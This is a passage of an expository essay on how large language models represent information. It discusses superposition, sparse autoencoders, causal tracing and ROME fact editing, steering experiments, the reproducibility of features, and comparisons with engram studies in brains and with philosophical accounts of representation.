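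Fintan Mallory, in *Formats of representation in large language models*, argues that these networks represent things in several ways, including through the directions of vectors and the distances between them. He also distinguishes what the weights store from what the activations represent while the network runs. On his view, a distance represents something only if the network has an operation that uses it. Attention heads perform such an operation when they compare the vectors of different tokens. Older recurrent networks compressed all earlier input into one vector and had no such operation. Mallory's condition is a useful test for brains too, since it distinguishes a geometry that other neurons respond to from one that only a researcher calculates.

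### Several features in one unit

A unit can respond to an odd mixture of properties because a layer can represent more features than it has units. Suppose a layer with two units has to represent three features: French, anger and cookery. Training could give them directions 120 degrees apart, such as (1, 0) for French, (−0.5, 0.87) for anger and (−0.5, −0.87) for cookery. To read a feature, a unit in the next layer multiplies each activation by the corresponding number in that feature's direction and adds the results. If French is the only feature present, the activations are 1 and 0, so the totals are 1 for French and −0.5 for each of the others. Setting negative totals to 0 then gives the right answer for all three.

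If the text is both French and angry, the activations are 0.5 and 0.87, and the readings for French and anger are only 0.5 each. This arrangement, called superposition, therefore works best when few features are present at once. The first unit's activation changes with all three features, so nobody could say which feature it stands for.

Researchers try to separate the features with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that they train on the first one's activations. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes its two parts. An encoder turns the activation vector *a* into a longer list of numbers, *z*, most of which are zero. A decoder multiplies each number in *z* by a direction and adds up the results to get *â*, a reconstruction of *a*. A common version minimises

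‖*a* − *â*‖² + λ(*z*₁ + *z*₂ + … + *z*ₘ)

where none of the numbers in *z* can be negative. The first term penalises a bad reconstruction, the second penalises using many features at once, and λ sets the balance. Other versions simply keep the few largest numbers in *z* and set the rest to zero. Each position in *z* is then a candidate feature, and researchers interpret it by looking at the texts that activate it.

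Suppose every French text in the data is also angry. The autoencoder could use two features for each text, but a single direction between French and anger would reconstruct the texts equally well at a lower penalty, so it would probably learn one feature for angry French. *From Approximation to Emergence* notes that no method based on reconstruction alone can reliably separate features that always occur together. Pohl and colleagues had the same problem with apples that were always red when ripe.

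In *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), Adly Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic used this method to find a Golden Gate Bridge feature in one version of the company's language model, Claude. The feature responded to mentions of the bridge in several languages and to pictures of it, much as one patient's neuron responded to Halle Berry's face and name. When the researchers held the feature at ten times its usual maximum activation, Claude said that it was the bridge. The feature passes the tests of observation and positive alteration, although nothing in ordinary use would activate it so strongly.

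### Looking for a stored fact

A feature that is active while a network reads about a bridge doesn't show where the network stores what it knows about the bridge. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, looked for such stored facts with a method called causal tracing. Given the words "The Space Needle is in the city of", the language model GPT-2 XL predicts "Seattle". The researchers ran it three times:

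1. They ran the sentence normally and saved all the internal vectors.
2. They ran it again after adding random noise to the vectors for "Space Needle", which made "Seattle" less likely.
3. They repeated the noisy run but restored one saved vector, at one token and one layer. The more this raised the probability of "Seattle", the more important they took that vector to be.

Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single vector in the middle of the network, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 points. Restoring what the feed-forward layers added at that token recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring what attention added recovered only 1.6. Meng and colleagues concluded that feed-forward layers in the middle of the network recall facts about a subject when the network processes the end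 of the subject's name.

Tracing shows which activations carry the fact, but the fact is stored in weights. The researchers therefore tried to change a fact by changing the weights of one layer, using a method they called ROME. They treated the weights as a memory that turns a key (the pattern for a subject) into a value (a pattern for something known about it). Suppose the key for the Space Needle is (1, 0) and the key for the Eiffel Tower is (0, 1), and the weights turn them into (3, 1) for Seattle and (2, 5) for Paris. The weights are then a table with the columns (3, 1) and (2, 5). Replacing the first column with (2, 5) moves the Space Needle to Paris without moving the Eiffel Tower. Real keys overlap, so ROME looks for new weights Ŵ that

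minimise ‖Ŵ*K* − *V*‖, subject to Ŵ*k* = *v*

where *k* and *v* are the key and value for the new fact, and *K* and *V* contain the other keys and their values. The condition makes the new fact exact, and the first part disturbs the others as little as possible.

In a standard test with 10,000 facts, a model edited with ROME gave the new answer 99.8 per cent of the time. Retraining one layer did almost as well, at 99.6 per cent, but the retrained model gave the new answer to only 47.2 per cent of reworded questions. ROME's edits worked better on reworded questions, which suggests that they changed a fact about the subject and not just the response to one sentence.

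*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested whether tracing shows where to edit a fact. The study traced 652 facts in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights. Many facts seemed to lie outside the layers that editing methods usually change, yet ROME could still change them. At layer 6, ROME's standard target, the correlation between how strongly tracing pointed to that layer and how well the edit worked was −0.13. In most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7 per cent of the variation in editing success, and adding the tracing results raised this to only 94.8 per cent.

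One reason is that ROME's average score was at least 96 per cent in every layer Hase and colleagues tested except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to explain. But they found much the same with other editing methods and measures of success. They also designed a task that closely matched tracing, in which the edit had to restore the right answer despite the noise. On this task, tracing did help to predict success, but the choice of layer still mattered far more.

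Meng and colleagues had suggested that any of the middle layers could store any fact, so it's not surprising that an edit works in several of them. Each layer adds to the same vector, and a strong enough addition at one layer can outweigh what the others contribute. A successful edit therefore shows that a layer can hold a fact, but the original fact may be stored somewhere else. A similar problem arises with Lashley's rats, which could relearn the light-dark habit with a different part of the brain from the one they had first used.

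According to *Representation Shattering in Transformers* (2024), later editing methods still relied on the assumption that tracing finds the right layers to edit. In that paper's small model, tracing also favoured the first of the two feed-forward layers, which agrees with Meng's result. This agreement doesn't answer Hase's objection, because a second trace can't show that tracing predicts where edits will work.

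### Edits at randomly chosen places

In experiments on mice, researchers often compare the chosen cells with randomly selected ones. Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, show how this comparison can fail in a language model. They repeated an experiment by Kenneth Li and colleagues, which trained a probe on the output of each of the model's 1,024 attention heads to tell true answers from false ones. They then selected the 16 heads with the most accurate probes and added to each the difference between its average activations for true and false answers, which made the model's answers more truthful.

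When Wang and Veitch did the same with 16 randomly chosen heads, it often had no noticeable effect. This was weaker evidence than it seemed that the 16 selected heads represented truthfulness, because the steering pattern came from the same activations as the probes and so was bound to be less precise in heads where the probes were inaccurate. They therefore used training to find the best possible edit for any given set of heads. At the 16 selected heads, the best edit worked about as well as adjusting all the heads, and at 16 random heads it often worked equally well. When they edited 24 heads one at a time, five were each enough on their own, although none of the five had an accurate probe.

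They conclude that a successful edit provides little or no evidence of location. This is convincing for the edits they trained, which are more like training a head to do something new than stimulating it. The original steering result may still be evidence of location, since the selected heads responded better to a simple push and kept a slight advantage on multiple-choice questions. The evidence for the shock and freezing cells in Pouget's mice is stronger than for the 16 heads, because light made the cells fire without training them to do anything new. Still, when activating random cells in a mouse has no effect, the cells may be irrelevant, or the experimenter may have activated them in the wrong pattern.

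### Searching the same network twice

If a sparse autoencoder finds the features that a network really uses, a second autoencoder should find them too. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested this by training autoencoders on the same network with the same data in the same order, changing only their random starting values. Paulo and Belrose paired the features of two autoencoders to make the pairs as similar as possible overall, and counted a feature as shared if its encoder and decoder directions were both within about 45 degrees of its partner's.

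Two autoencoders trained on Pythia, a small language model, had about 33,000 features each and shared 42 per cent of them. Two trained on the larger Llama 3 had 131,000 features each and shared 30 per cent. Some of the unshared features were meaningful. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, while its closest match in the other autoencoder responded to single characters inside longer words.

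Paulo and Belrose trained nine autoencoders on Pythia, and about 35 per cent of the features in any one of them appeared in none of the other eight. If each autoencoder were finding a different sample of one long list of real features, this share should fall towards zero as researchers train more of them. It fell slowly as they added autoencoders, and a curve that levelled off above zero fitted the results better than one that fell to zero. This counts against a single list that researchers could eventually complete, although nine is a small number from which to predict a limit.

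The share of features in common also depends on the method. Earlier studies of GPT-2, which used smaller autoencoders of a different design, found that more than 90 per cent of features were shared. Paulo and Belrose found more agreement with that design and with longer training, but less when the autoencoders had more features. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) warns that an autoencoder's functional behaviour does not guarantee that its features are reproducible.

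Larger autoencoders can also divide a general feature into more specific ones. A feature for words beginning with L may not activate on "lion" because another feature already responds to that word. Two autoencoders can divide the same activity differently without either being wrong, just as one map may divide a country into counties and another into river basins. Paulo and Belrose therefore regard the features as a useful way of dividing the activity, not as the complete set that the network uses.

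Mace's demand that researchers re-identify a vehicle with different tools is thus hard to meet even inside a single network, where they can measure every activation. They still have to decide which differences between two patterns matter.

### Several explanations of one behaviour

In a small enough network, researchers can check every possible explanation. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three units each to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. They found 85 circuits, or subsets of the network's units and connections, that could compute XOR perfectly on their own. For each circuit, they then looked for consistent ways to interpret its units as performing simple logical operations, and found about 536 on average, or 45,543 in all.

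One possible algorithm checks that at least one input is true and that they are not both true. Another checks whether the first input is true without the second, or the second without the first. The two algorithms always give the same answer but have different intermediate steps. Méloux and colleagues looked for these steps in the network by changing its activations and checking whether the output changed as it would under each algorithm. Both algorithms passed this test perfectly, and each could be located in several places.

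The 85 circuits are less surprising than the 536 interpretations, because a network with spare units will contain many subsets that are sufficient for its task. The same would be true of a habit stored in 1,000 cells if any 300 were enough. The interpretations are more troubling because researchers can agree on the circuit and still disagree about what its parts compute. With only four possible inputs, though, there is very little behaviour to explain in each unit, so many descriptions will fit it. The number of explanations fell when Méloux and colleagues trained networks to do several tasks at once, at least up to four tasks, but rose steeply when they made the networks larger.

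They admit that language models may not have this problem, but point out that somebody would have to show why not. They suggest that researchers could either accept any explanation that lets them predict and control the network, or impose stricter tests, such as requiring an explanation to account for the parts it leaves out. The first option is close to Egan's attitude to content. The second could rule out some of the rival explanations, but nobody knows whether it would leave only one.

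### What different networks have in common

Networks trained separately have some things in common, but these are seldom single units. In 2024 Wes Gurnee and colleagues compared five versions of GPT-2 trained from different random starts and found that only 1 to 5 per cent of units consistently responded to the same inputs across versions.

Networks with different units can still have similar relations between their activation patterns. In 2000 Aarre Laakso and Garrison Cottrell trained networks to classify colours, giving them different numbers of units and different codes for the same colours. The distances between colours in the networks' activation spaces were still highly correlated across networks. The philosopher Paul Churchland used this result to argue that two networks can share contents without sharing units. According to Shea, Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore denied that such similarities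 have anything to do with content. Shea thinks they do, because networks with different weights and numbers of units can have the same clusters playing the same role.

Much larger networks show a weaker form of this agreement. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024), Minyoung Huh and colleagues tested whether language models and models trained on images place the same items close together. Better language models matched the image models more closely. But the highest score was only about 0.16 out of a possible 1, and they left open whether the remaining difference was mostly noise.

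A similar geometry could just reflect similar data, so testing whether one network can use another's activity is more informative. In 2021 Yamini Bansal and colleagues joined the early layers of one image-recognition network to the later layers of another, with a simple trained layer in between. The combined networks often lost little accuracy, even when the originals had learned in different ways, so the later layers could evidently use another network's activity. The joining layer contributed to this result, as the trained edits did in Wang and Veitch's experiment, but a simple layer can't do much by itself. This is the best evidence that different networks can share a vehicle, if one describes the vehicle coarsely enough to ignore the joining layer.

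Another approach defines a vehicle by its effects from the start. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew, Lindsey and colleagues (2026) looked in Claude for patterns that the model is ready to put into words. Their tool, the Jacobian lens, is named after the Jacobian, a table of how much each output would change if each activation changed slightly. The lens averages an activation's effect on later output over many contexts (MindBlog, *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?*, 2026). Gurnee and colleagues call the resulting set of patterns the J-space.

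Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) compares the J-space with the global workspace, a proposed system in the brain that makes a small part of its activity available for speech, reasoning and planning. The paper gives the example of planning a shopping trip, which people can describe and control, unlike the adjustments that keep them upright. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), the neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache place the J-space in a band of layers in the middle of the network. *J-Space*, a post on Hugging Face, reproduces a small example in another language model and adds that the findings do not show whether Claude has experiences.

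The lens has an advantage over an autoencoder because it measures effects instead of learning a list of features from a random start. It also partly answers Baker and colleagues' question about use, since a pattern belongs to the J-space only if it tends to affect what the model writes. But because the researchers chose to look for effects on words, the lens could miss a pattern that affects the model's calculations without making any particular word more likely. The J-space is therefore at most one kind of vehicle among several.

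### Where networks differ from brains

A network with frozen weights doesn't drift. The same sentence produces the same activations next month as today, so a probe that works now will still work then. A similar problem arises only when a company trains the model further, and researchers can keep a copy of the old version to compare with the new one. Drift therefore doesn't explain why it is hard to recognise one autoencoder's features in another. Researchers who study brains face both problems.

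Language models also learn differently from animals. A mouse can learn to fear a box in a few minutes, and researchers can label the small group of cells that were active at the time. A language model usually learns a fact from many texts, mixed in with texts about other things, and training adjusts nearly all the weights a little at each step, so no small set of weights changes only when the model learns where the Space Needle is. A ROME edit is in some ways closer to an engram, because it is a lasting change made by one known event, but it shows only where the researchers put the new fact, not where training had put the old one.

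A language model trained only on text has no body and has never seen the Space Needle, so its activations may represent only how people write about the tower, rather than the tower itself. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, argue that a model's internal states can refer to things outside language, regardless of how people interpret those states. *Intro to the Symposium*, by Sprevak and Fallon, summarises their more recent view that this requires neither senses nor a body. It also reports an opposing argument by Nina Poth and Annika Schuster, who think AI researchers use a fundamentally different concept of representation from cognitive scientists, with different standards for content, error and use. Probing and editing can't settle this disagreement, because both sides can accept every measurement of the activations and still differ on whether those activations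 represent the tower.
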